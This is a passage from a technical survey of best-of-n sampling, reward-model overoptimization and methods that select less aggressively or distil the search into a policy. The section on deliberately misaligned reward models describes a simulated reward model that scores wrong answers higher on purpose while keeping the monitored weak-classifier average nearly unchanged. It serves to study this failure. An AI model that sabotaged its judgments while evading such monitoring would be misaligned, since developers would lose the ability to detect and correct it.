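| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K, 6 for MMLU and 4 for MATH. Only the smallest reward model made best-of-n clearly worse than a single answer, and only on GSM8K. These figures were measured at a single large $n$, so accuracy with the better reward models may also have peaked at a smaller $n$ and then fallen, but not below that of the base policy.

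Gui and colleagues looked for declines in a public collection of answers covering five kinds of task, four base policies and a range of learned reward models. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. The collection has only 32 answers per prompt, so they couldn't detect faults that appear only at larger $n$. These results suggest the worst cases in the theory are uncommon with current reward models at modest $n$, at least on problems with checkable answers.

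### Deliberately misaligned reward models

A capable reward model with aims of its own might also give wrong scores on purpose. *best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, simulates this with competition mathematics problems. Its author first trained ordinary classifiers to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones and used them for best-of-n. Accuracy often rose and then fell as $n$ grew, much as in the experiment by Cobbe and colleagues.

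The author then built an adversarial score from two classifiers, one weak and one strong. The weak one stands for the judgment that developers can check, and the strong one for what the misaligned model knows about correctness. Best-of-n selected the answer with the highest value of

$$(1-\epsilon)\, r_{\text{weak}} - \epsilon\, r_{\text{strong}}$$

With a small $\epsilon$, this score ranks candidates in the same order as the weak classifier unless their weak scores are almost tied, in which case it ranks the one with the lower strong score higher. Suppose one solution gets 0.900 from the weak classifier and 0.95 from the strong one, and another gets 0.895 and 0.05. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the second solution has the higher adversarial score. Choosing it over the first lowers the weak classifier's score by only 0.005 but the strong classifier's by 0.90.

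In the experiments, a small $\epsilon$ greatly reduced the share of correct solutions without noticeably lowering the weak classifier's average score, so a developer who monitored only that average would have missed the drop. Unlike in ordinary reward-model error, the overrated answers here were chosen for being wrong.

The post warns against reading too much into the result, because the strong classifier never had to learn to imitate the weak one, and an actual misaligned model might not manage to stay so close to it. According to the post, developers would also have little reason to rely on an untrusted reward model when they could use the signal that trained it. In this setup, though, a smaller $n$ would have been safer, since fewer candidates leave fewer near-ties for a misaligned model to exploit.

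## Ways to select less aggressively

The simplest way to limit the damage from reward-model errors is to draw fewer answers, but a smaller sample is less likely to contain a good one. Other methods keep the larger sample and change either the scores or the rule for choosing among the candidates. Nearly all of these methods have a setting that the developer must choose, so it is fairer to compare them with best-of-n at a well-chosen $n$ than at the largest $n$ that compute allows.

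### Choosing n from true labels

A developer who can get some true labels, from careful human judges or from problems with known answers, can measure which $n$ works best. The developer draws a pool of, say, 64 answers for each test prompt, labels them, and uses the pooling method from *WebGPT* to estimate the true reward at every $n$ up to 64. For $n$ of 8 or more, it is almost enough to label the half of the pool that the reward model scores highest, because the winner of a random subset comes from the other half less than once in 250 times.

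The number of test prompts limits how precisely $n$ can be chosen. Suppose that for 10 percent of prompts, going from $n = 16$ to $n = 64$ changes whether the returned answer is correct. The estimated change in accuracy then has a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points with 100 test prompts and roughly 1 point with 1,000. A small test set is therefore enough to rule out a very bad $n$ but not to locate the exact optimum.

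Tuning $n$ loses little when the reward model is good, because a large $n$ then performs best in the measurements. But the same $n$ is used for every prompt, and Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know where overoptimization begins on a particular prompt. The test can also miss rare failures. In the earlier example, best-of-64 returned the rare exploit 0.64 percent of the time, so a test on 100 such prompts would miss it about half the time.

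### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all score the same answer. If one member overrates an answer and the others don't, their disagreement is a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{weighted}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \rho \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

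The last formula subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a weight $\rho$. The table shows the results of applying all three formulas to two answers, with $\rho = 0.5$.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer P | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Answer Q | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The mean ranks Q higher because of one very high score, while the other two rules rank P higher. Taking the minimum requires the members' scores to share a zero point, since comparisons determine only the differences between a reward model's scores. If one member scored every answer three points lower than the others, it would nearly always supply the minimum, and the ensemble would behave like a single model.

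Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in an experiment modeled on the one by Gao and colleagues. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the true reward, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the proxies had 44 million. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same comparisons, differing only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the training data. In half of the experiment, the researchers reversed 25 percent of the labels to match roughly how often human annotators disagree.

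The best-of-n experiments went up to $n = 12{,}500$. The final true reward was about 30 percent higher with an ensemble than with an average single proxy when the labels were clean, and up to about 75 percent higher when they were noisy. The worst-case and variance rules showed no overoptimization in either condition, but the mean still overoptimized with noisy labels.

These gains are measured at the largest $n$. A single proxy would have lost by less if sampling had stopped at its best $n$, so the percentages don't show how much an ensemble improves on well-tuned best-of-n.

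With PPO, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to either rule eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single proxy, preventing overoptimization required a weight 20 times as large, which substantially lowered the true reward.

The worst-case rule has no weight to tune, and the other rule worked well with several values of its weight $\rho$. Both need a modest amount of extra compute, because developers only fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model and then score each answer $k$ times. If the reward model is already good, the worst-case rule can lower performance by rejecting excellent answers that one copy scores too low.

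The greater weakness is that the members may all make the same mistake. Later in 2023, *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein and colleagues reported that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but that these shared errors keep them from eliminating it. For example, if the members learned from the same comparisons and the annotators tended to prefer long answers, every member would learn to overrate length, so the members wouldn't disagree about it.

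Errors shared by all members of an ensemble limit how much averaging helps. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the true reward and the error both had variance 1, and the answer selected from 100 had an expected true reward of 1.77. Suppose half of the error variance is common to all members and half is independent. Averaging five members then raises the expected true reward to 1.98. Averaging infinitely many raises it only to 2.05, while a perfect reward model would reach 2.51.

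### Preferring typical answers

Another way to change the score is to add a bonus for being typical of what the base policy produces. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, return the candidate with the highest value of

$$r(x, y) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y'} U(y, y')$$

where the sum runs over all $n$ candidates and $U$ measures how similar two answers are in meaning. They compute $U$ by turning each answer into a vector with a language model and taking the cosine of the angle between the vectors. With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary best-of-n, and with a very large $\beta$ it ignores the reward model and returns the most central answer. For example, if an overrated answer leads a typical one by 0.15 in score but trails it by 0.20 in average similarity, any $\beta$ above 0.75 reverses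 the order.

Jinnai and colleagues tried using the base policy's own probabilities, as the KL penalty does, but in most cases this was no better than best-of-n. A policy that always returns one particular answer is $-\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ nats from the base policy, and for long answers this distance is large and varies widely. It ranged from 627 to 5,870 across 128 answers to a single question about Broadway actors. Using probabilities also means treating "I will do it" and "I'll do it" as unrelated answers, although they mean the same thing.

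Average similarity tracks how central an answer is. When Jinnai and colleagues reduced the answer vectors to their ten main dimensions, the correlation between average similarity and distance from the center was −0.85.

They tested the method on instruction-following prompts and on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, with up to 128 answers per prompt. The proxies were weak, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40 with the reward model that served as the true reward. The regularized method beat best-of-n in a wide range of settings. All the methods chose from the same candidates, so the comparison is fair at each $n$, but it doesn't show whether the regularized method beats best-of-n when best-of-n uses its best $n$.

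The developer needs a similarity measure that suits the task and a small set of labeled prompts for choosing $\beta$. When the reward model is good, the bonus makes unusual answers less likely to be chosen even if they are better. It also can't correct a fault that most of the candidates share, because answers with that fault are typical.

### Choosing at random among high scorers

A developer can also leave the scores unchanged and select among the answers less aggressively. Soft best-of-n draws one of the candidates at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the candidate's score. A low temperature $\tau$ makes the choice close to ordinary best-of-n, and a high one makes it close to a uniform random draw. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, draws uniformly at random from the top fraction $q$ of answers.

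The table shows both rules applied to five candidates with $\tau = 0.2$ and $q = 40$ percent. The last two rows give the average true reward, first if every score is right and then if answer 1's true reward is only 0.20.

| Answer | Score | Best-of-5 | Soft best-of-5 | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 100% | 53% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0% | 6% | 0% |
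| 5 | 0.20 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| True reward, all scores right | | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| True reward, answer 1 overrated | | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Both rules lose some reward when the scores are right and gain more when the top score is badly wrong. In this example, the quantilizer does better on average than best-of-5 if the top answer is overrated this way more than 20 percent of the time. For soft best-of-5, the break-even point is about 31 percent.

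As $n$ grows, soft best-of-n approaches the KL-optimal policy with the same $\tau$. The temperature therefore limits the optimization pressure on the reward model, however large $n$ gets. But like the KL penalty, soft best-of-n is vulnerable to rare answers with extreme scores.

### How quantilizers bound harm

A quantilizer responds to an extreme score in the same way as to any other score in the top fraction. It therefore multiplies the base probability of any answer by at most $1/q$. If $h(y) \geq 0$ is the harm that answer $y$ would do, then

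$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[h] \leq \frac{1}{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[h]$$

This holds for every measure of harm, including kinds of harm nobody has thought of. If the base policy gives a disastrous answer one time in 100,000, a quantilizer with $q = 10$ percent gives one at most one time in 10,000, even if the reward model gives every disastrous answer the highest score.

Best-of-10 has the same bound, since best-of-n makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely. But the quantilizer scores higher within that limit, with answers at the 95th percentile on average, compared with the 91st for best-of-10. Best-of-n needs $n = 19$ to reach the 95th percentile, which almost doubles the worst-case harm. No rule with the same limit has a higher average score than the quantilizer, because the quantilizer already gives the top answers as much probability as the limit allows.

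The guarantee limits harm only relative to the base policy, so a developer has to know roughly how much harm the base policy does, and a tenfold increase may be unacceptable. The limit also multiplies over repeated decisions, as it did for best-of-128 in the apple game. A useful bound on a whole episode therefore requires applying the rule to complete courses of action rather than to each decision.

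When the reward model is good, a quantilizer gives up some true reward. If true reward follows a standard normal distribution and the model's scores match it exactly, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10 percent of answers averages 1.75, while best-of-100 averages 2.51. Drawing more samples doesn't close this gap, because the quantilizer still picks from the whole top tenth.

Sriraman and Block derive the same selection rule differently, by looking for the policy with the highest average score after a penalty on any probability that exceeds $M$ times the base policy's. The solution is to draw from the top $1/M$ of answers. The system draws $N$ answers and returns a random one from the highest-scoring $N/M$, rounded up. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $M = 50$, for example, it chooses among the top 20. Each draw in the top group has at most an $M/N$ chance of selection, so no answer's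 probability exceeds $M$ times the base policy's, even with a finite sample.

The advantage over best-of-n is that $M$ determines how much the reward model's errors can matter, while $N$ only determines how precisely the system finds the top fraction. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the loss in win rate is the same as for best-of-n, with $M$ in place of $n$, plus $1/N$. The part of the bound that comes from wrongly ranked pairs therefore does not depend on $N$. Sriraman and Block support the rule with proofs, not experiments. They note that a developer still has to tune $M$ and that a well-tuned best-of-n performs similarly, so they expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice unless the developer needs a guarantee that holds as the sample grows.

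### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues also separate the number of samples from the strength of selection, but their rule pays attention to the size of the scores. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, has a setting $\beta$ for how cautious it should be and works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ answers from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the average of $\max\{(r - \lambda)/\beta,\, 0\}$ over the $N$ answers equals 1.
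3. Give each answer the weight $w = \max\{(r - \lambda)/\beta,\, 0\}$. Answers that score below the threshold get zero.
4. Go through a set of $N$ answers in order, accepting each one with probability $w\beta/(R_{\max} - \lambda)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. Return the first one accepted.
5. If the algorithm accepts none of them, return one more draw from the base policy.

In the theoretical version of the algorithm, step 4 uses new answers, but in their experiments Huang and colleagues reused the answers from step 1. When the algorithm accepted none of them, they returned the best-of-n answer.

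With the five candidates above and $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.65. Answers 1, 2 and 3 score 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 above it, so their weights are 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and the average over all five is 1. If the highest possible score is 1, the algorithm accepts these answers with probabilities of 86, 43 and 14 percent. If it keeps drawing from the five at random until it accepts one, it returns them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. The average true reward is 0.88 if the scores are right and 0.43 if answer 1 is overrated.

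The rule comes from replacing the KL divergence in the usual objective with the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence squares the factor by which an answer's probability changes, so it heavily penalizes making a rare answer much more likely. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that factor. A policy with the same KL divergence from the base policy as best-of-64 could return the earlier one-in-10,000 exploit up to 42 percent of the time. A policy with the same $\chi^2$ divergence as best-of-64 could return it at most 5.6 percent of the time.

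Limiting the $\chi^2$ divergence also limits how wrong the reward model can be, on average, about the selected answers. If $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the base policy's answers, then its average error on another policy's answers is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{1 + 2D_{\chi^2}}$. The algorithm is pessimistic in that it discounts high scores where the reward model could be badly wrong.

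Soft best-of-n would need far more samples than InferenceTimePessimism to reproduce its target policy faithfully. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the regularization parameter is 0.1 for both methods, simulating the KL-optimal policy by rejection sampling can take around $e^{10}$, or 22,000, samples. InferenceTimePessimism needs around 10, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

To match the lower bound on loss from the coverage analysis, $\beta$ has to be about $\varepsilon$ divided by the square root of the coverage coefficient, but developers rarely know $\varepsilon$ or the coefficient. For any fixed $\beta$, performance is guaranteed never to drop below a certain floor as $N$ grows, though it may still decline somewhat if it starts above that floor.

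### InferenceTimePessimism against tuned best-of-n

Huang and colleagues compared their algorithm with best-of-8,192 on grade-school word problems from GSM8K. The table shows the relative change in accuracy from the base policy with their weakest and strongest-looking reward models, OASST and ArmoRM.

| Base policy | OASST, best-of-8,192 | OASST, Pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-8,192 | ArmoRM, Pessimism |
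|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With OASST, the algorithm turned a clear loss into a gain or no change. With ArmoRM, its caution did not help, and it lost about ten points with Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues found that, on one problem, ArmoRM scored one correct answer above every wrong one, so a larger $n$ could only help. They acknowledge that the algorithm may be too conservative in such cases.

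The table compares the algorithm at its best $\beta$ with best-of-n at a very large $n$. Huang and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly when $n$ was also tuned, which they attribute to the tasks having right-or-wrong answers. Sriraman and Block are more critical of the algorithm. They conclude that tuned best-of-n mostly did better, but they also count cases where it reached the same accuracy with fewer samples.

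InferenceTimePessimism has yet to be adequately tested with graded rewards, such as the quality of a whole proof, where it should have an advantage in theory. Huang and colleagues ran a small comparison on open-ended instructions, but with 128 questions and five repetitions, the results were too noisy to distinguish the methods.

The stronger practical argument for the algorithm is that a poor choice of its setting, $\beta$, does less damage. In most of the paper's tests, it overoptimized less than best-of-n across a range of $\beta$ values, although avoiding overoptimization altogether usually required tuning. A developer who can't measure the true reward, and so can't tune either method, may reasonably prefer the algorithm for this reason.

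### Adapting to each prompt

All these methods use the same setting for every prompt, though a reward model may be reliable on one prompt and not on another. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the selection rule to each prompt by looking at how the highest scores are distributed. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ answers and score them on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Take the top $K$ scores, where $K$ is about $\sqrt{N}$, and measure how tightly they crowd toward the maximum. With $r_{(i)}$ as the $i$-th highest score, the measure is
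$$\hat{\kappa} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln \frac{1 - r_{(K+1)}}{1 - r_{(i)}}$$
3. Set $\alpha = 1 + \hat{\kappa}/(\hat{\kappa} + \kappa_0)$, where $\kappa_0$ is a typical value of $\hat{\kappa}$, such as the median across prompts.
4. Draw one of the candidates with probability proportional to $\left[1 + (\alpha - 1)\, r/\tau\right]^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$.

When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the last formula becomes $e^{r/\tau}$, and the method is soft best-of-n. When $\alpha$ is 2, the weight rises only linearly with the score, which is more cautious. For the five candidates above, $K$ is 2 and $\hat{\kappa}$ is 1.10. If $\kappa_0$ is also 1.10, then $\alpha$ is 1.5. With $\tau = 0.2$, the method then returns answer 1 32 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for soft best-of-n. The average true reward is 0.75 if the scores are right and 0.50 if answer 1 is overrated.

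Hsu and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed when many answers score close to the maximum. This differs from the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier, which are rare and have no upper limit. They reason that aggressive selection gains little and mostly exploits errors when high scores are common, but that the system needs it to benefit from high scores when they are rare.

Experiments with Best-of-Tails covered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using three base policies, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per prompt. As $N$ grew, the true reward of best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically rose and then fell, while InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails avoided the decline and reached higher peaks than InferenceTimePessimism. These results are evidence that Best-of-Tails is robust at large $N$, but they don't establish how much it gains over best-of-n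 when sampling stops at best-of-n's own peak.

The comparison with InferenceTimePessimism may also be unfair, because the formula Hsu and colleagues give for it leaves out the threshold $\lambda$ and makes an answer's weight proportional to its score. Under this formula, an answer scoring 0.95 is less than twice as likely as one scoring 0.50, whatever the setting, while the original algorithm can give the lower-scoring answer no weight. If the experiments used the simplified formula, they understated what the original algorithm can do.

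The method needs values for $\tau$, $\kappa_0$ and $K$, and Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate $\hat{\kappa}$ can be unreliable with fewer than 50 answers. More fundamentally, the distribution of scores can't show whether the scores are right. When many answers score near the maximum, true labels are needed to tell whether the reward model overrates a common style or the prompt is easy and most of the answers are good.

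## What changes when the optimization is trained into the policy

Best-of-n sampling and the gentler selection rules generate new candidates for every query. Distillation trains a policy to produce directly what the search would have selected, so developers run the search only once, on the training prompts. For example, running best-of-64 on 10,000 training prompts takes 640,000 answers. The distilled policy then generates one answer per query instead of 64, so it saves that many answers after about 10,000 queries, not counting the compute used for the training itself.

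Training the policy against the reward model stores the result of the optimization in the policy's weights. The optimization's success depends on how well training goes, and whatever the policy learns from the reward model's errors stays in those weights.

### Training on the winners

The simplest form of distillation is rejection-sampling fine-tuning:

1. For each training prompt, draw $n$ answers from the base policy.
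2. Score them with the reward model and keep the best one.
3. Fine-tune the policy to make the kept answers more probable.

If $\pi_n$ is the best-of-n policy, the third step minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_n}\left[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the result would be $\pi_n$ itself. In practice, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found that the method improved only marginally on the base policy. They attribute this to inefficient use of data, since the method discards every losing answer. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, also found that the method could not combine high reward with a small KL divergence.

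Expert iteration repeats the three steps, drawing each round's candidates from the newly trained policy. The search is the expert that the policy imitates, and a better policy gives the next search better candidates. If four answers are each already the best of four, the best of them is the best of 16. So if the policy copied the search perfectly, $M$ rounds of best-of-$n$ would be equivalent to best-of-$n^M$. The table applies this to best-of-2, using the KL formula for best-of-$n$.

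| Rounds of best-of-2 | Answers drawn per prompt | Equivalent $n$ | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 12 | 64 | 3.17 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 5.93 |
| 16 | 32 | 65,536 | 10.09 |

These figures are ideal, since real rounds copy the search imperfectly, but they show that compute no longer limits how far the optimization can go. Expert iteration could in principle move the policy 10 nats with 32 answers per training prompt, instead of about 60,000 per query, which is far enough to make the one-in-10,000 exploit from the earlier example almost certain.

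### Matching the best-of-n distribution

Newer methods use the formula for the best-of-n distribution instead of only its samples. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, a paper from Google DeepMind, minimize a weighted sum of two KL divergences, known as the Jeffreys divergence:

$$(1-\beta)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_n)$$

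The first term averages over the answers that best-of-n returns and penalizes the policy for giving any of them low probability. Minimizing this term alone is the same as rejection-sampling fine-tuning and tends to produce a policy that spreads its probability too widely. The second term averages over the policy's own answers and penalizes those that best-of-n would seldom return. Without the first term, it can make the policy concentrate on a few safe answers.

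Minimizing the second term is a form of reinforcement learning. Best-of-n is the KL-optimal policy when the reward is the logarithm of an answer's percentile, so minimizing this term means maximizing that logarithm under a KL penalty. This reward favors avoiding bad answers over finding excellent ones, since moving from the 10th percentile to the 50th adds 1.61, while going from the 50th to the 99th adds only 0.68. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method harder to hack than ordinary reinforcement learning, though it would still favor a bad answer that the reward model placed at the 99th percentile.

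On a summarization task with $n = 8$, weighting the two terms equally reduced both divergences. Using the first term alone raised the percentiles less.

The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three answers per prompt at each training step. One comes from the policy and two from an anchor, a copy of the policy whose weights trail slightly behind. J-BOND makes the better anchor answer more probable, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and gives the policy's own answer a reward of $-\ln 16$ if it scores below both anchor answers and 0 otherwise. The penalty is calibrated so that a median answer, which scores below both anchor answers a quarter of the time, gets an average reward of $-\frac{1}{4}\ln 16 = \ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. As the anchor follows the policy, the procedure becomes a continuous form of expert iteration with best-of-2.

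Google used J-BOND to train several open models, including Gemma 1.1. On Gemma 7B, it achieved higher reward at a given KL divergence than standard reinforcement learning did at any of four penalty strengths. Sessa and colleagues see it as an advantage that the reward keeps rising without anyone choosing $n$ in advance. But this also means that nothing in the method stops training when the true reward starts to fall.

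The variational method of Amini and colleagues uses only the second of the two divergences and optimizes it with PPO. Raising $n$ requires no extra samples because it only increases the weight of the percentiles relative to the KL penalty. Estimating the percentiles takes a lot of compute, but they do this once, before training. Estimates from 250 samples per prompt were statistically indistinguishable from estimates from 600 on all 5,000 prompts, and even 32 samples gave competitive results. But samples of this size can't distinguish the best answer in 1,000 from the best in a million, so a huge $n$ would optimize the reward less strongly than its value suggests.

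BoNBoN, the method of Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, learns from the worst candidate as well as the best. Under a perfect copy of best-of-n, the log-probability of the best candidate relative to the worst would exceed its value under the base policy by an average of

$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{1}{k}$$

For $n = 8$ this is 18.2 nats. BoNBoN trains the policy toward that number and adds the ordinary loss on the winning samples. In dialogue experiments, it beat the base policy more often than other training methods did for a similar change in answer length. It did worse in summarization tests by Amini and colleagues, where its average reward at high sampling temperatures was close to or below the base policy's. Each of the three papers reports that its own method beat the alternatives it tested, so the ranking among them is unsettled.

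### How much of the gain survives

All the distilled policies that Amini and colleagues tested performed worse than the search they were trained to imitate. In their summarization experiment, they used a reward model with 2.8 billion parameters for training and search, and a separate one with 6.9 billion to evaluate the results. Best-of-100 had the highest average reward and win rate at every sampling temperature, and the variational method came closest. They report the averages only as curves, but print the scores for one Reddit post.

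| Source of the summary | Judge's score | Share of best-of-100's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 3.08 | 0% |
| PPO on the reward model's score | 4.59 | 25% |
| Variational best-of-100 | 6.79 | 61% |
| Best-of-100 | 9.18 | 100% |

This example uses one post and one summary per method, so 61 percent may be far from the average. The methods' ranking matches the averages at low temperatures, where the variational method clearly beat PPO. At higher temperatures, the two won about equally often.

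Distillation also leaves a reward-result gap. The trained policy writes answers that score lower than those the search selected, even though the base policy could already write those higher-scoring answers. One likely reason is that best-of-n compares finished answers, whereas the distilled policy has to choose each word before the answer is complete. To copy the search exactly, it would need the equivalent of a perfect value function, which guided decoding also rarely has.

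The loss is sometimes acceptable, because a policy that doesn't reach the highest scores also avoids the reward model's largest errors. In this experiment, the search's extra gain is more likely to be real because a separate reward model judged it, though the two reward models may share mistakes.

### Keeping a verifier at run time

Distillation can also teach a policy to search within one long answer by writing an attempt, noticing that it fails and trying again. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of imitation with methods that use a verifier, which here means any signal of whether a solution is correct.

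In their theory, two learners each get $m$ training examples and a budget of $H$ tokens per problem. One imitates correct solutions from an expert, and the other learns from the base policy's own solutions, labeled with their rewards. A solution scores one point for every token of budget left after it reaches the right answer, so earlier answers score higher. Ignoring constants and logarithms, every imitation method loses at least $H/\sqrt{m}$ points relative to a good expert in the worst case, while a simple verifier-based method loses at most $H/m$. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the budget, the first bound grows like $\sqrt{H}$ and the second stays constant. For example, when $H$ and $m$ both increase from 1,024 to 16,384, the first bound rises from 32 to 128 and the second stays at 1.

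The result depends on two properties of the base policy. Its solutions must vary a lot in how quickly they reach the answer, because an imitator then uses its data to copy slow solutions as well as fast ones. It must also have a reasonable chance of beating its own average by a clear margin, so that the reward labels can be used to identify better solutions. Setlur and colleagues found that, for one choice of margin, about a quarter of a Llama model's correct solutions to mathematics problems beat the average by at least that much.

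The theorem applies to a method that trains a verifier and then optimizes the policy against it, so reinforcement learning counts as verifier-based too. It therefore doesn't show that the verifier has to stay in use after training. The evidence for checking answers at run time comes from the experiments.

Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to imitate a series of wrong solutions followed by a right one. They compared these models with best-of-n, using a verifier trained on labeled solutions. On the MATH problems, best-of-n matched the imitators' accuracy with about an eighth of the tokens, or with less than a sixth of the training data. They also tested s1, a published model distilled from the reasoning of one of Google's Gemini models. At equal token budgets, picking the best of several short answers worked better than having s1 generate longer reasoning.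 The budgets count generated tokens but not the verifier's computation.

Distillation beat best-of-n by 2.1 percentage points on problems where the base policy's solutions varied little. Best-of-n led by 2.6 points where variation was medium and by 4.7 points where it was high.

The problems have answers that a program can check, so the verifier learned from correct labels. A reward model trained on human preferences would usually be less accurate, and the advantage of keeping it might shrink or vanish at large $n$. The language-model experiments also don't test the stronger alternative, a policy trained by reinforcement learning against the same verifier. Setlur and colleagues trained such a policy only on a small synthetic task. It nearly matched the expert until the budget became large, when the verifier grew less accurate and the policy probably began to exploit its errors.

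### Why a reward model can teach more than its data

It is surprising that a reward model helps at all, because it learns only from the human comparisons, and a developer could train the policy on those directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by making the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that both methods produce the same policy under idealized conditions, chiefly that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences and that optimization is perfect.

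The experiments came out differently. They used the same human comparisons between summaries and the same DPO loss for two versions of training. In the direct version, the policy trained on the comparisons themselves. In the indirect version, a reward model trained on the comparisons ranked 25 new summaries for each prompt, and the policy learned from the best and the worst. The indirect version therefore distills search into the policy, similar to BoNBoN. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's summary to one written by a person.

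| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, with two passes over the data | 52.2% | |
| DPO on the base policy's answers, ranked by the reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on the directly trained policy's answers, ranked by the reward model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Using a reward model as an intermediate step gained about six points without new human judgments. The reward variance that Razin and colleagues studied can't explain this gain, because the loss depends only on which answer ranked higher.

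The explanation best supported in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* is that checking an output is often easier than generating one. A rule for recognizing a good summary may be fairly simple even when a rule for writing one is not, and a simple rule takes fewer examples to learn. Optimizing against the reward model then limits training to policies that are optimal for some simple rule, a much smaller set than all the policies the network could represent.

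If this is right, it also supports scoring answers at run time. A reward model that has learned the simpler rule should generalize better to new prompts than a policy trained to learn the harder one, and could catch some of the policy's mistakes. Extending the result to run time is an inference, since the experiments measured only training. The argument doesn't apply where checking is also hard, such as when judging whether a long-term plan is wise.

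### Training a policy for the search that will use it

Developers who intend to keep the search can train the policy to be good at supplying candidates for it. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025) do this in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*. They train the policy to maximize the true reward of the answer that best-of-n returns, rather than the average reward of single answers.

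Training the optimization into the policy changes which problems matter. If each sampled answer is right with probability $s$ and the verifier is perfect, best-of-n succeeds with probability $1-(1-s)^n$. A small increase in $s$ raises that probability by about $n(1-s)^{n-1}$ times the increase.

| Chance that one answer is right | Slope, $n = 1$ | Slope, $n = 32$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | practically 0 |
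| 10% | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2% | 1 | 17 |

When the policy gets 32 attempts at each problem, the problems it solves half the time need no further work, so training concentrates on those it hardly ever solves. Training also favors varied answers, because 32 copies of the same wrong solution are no more useful than one.

When Chow and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, its best-of-32 accuracy on MATH rose from 26.8 to 30.8 percent, and its accuracy on single answers rose from 22 to 26 percent. In a separate run that used correctness itself to choose the winner, the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right rose from 60 to 67 percent. This chance, called pass@32, is the accuracy a perfect verifier would achieve.

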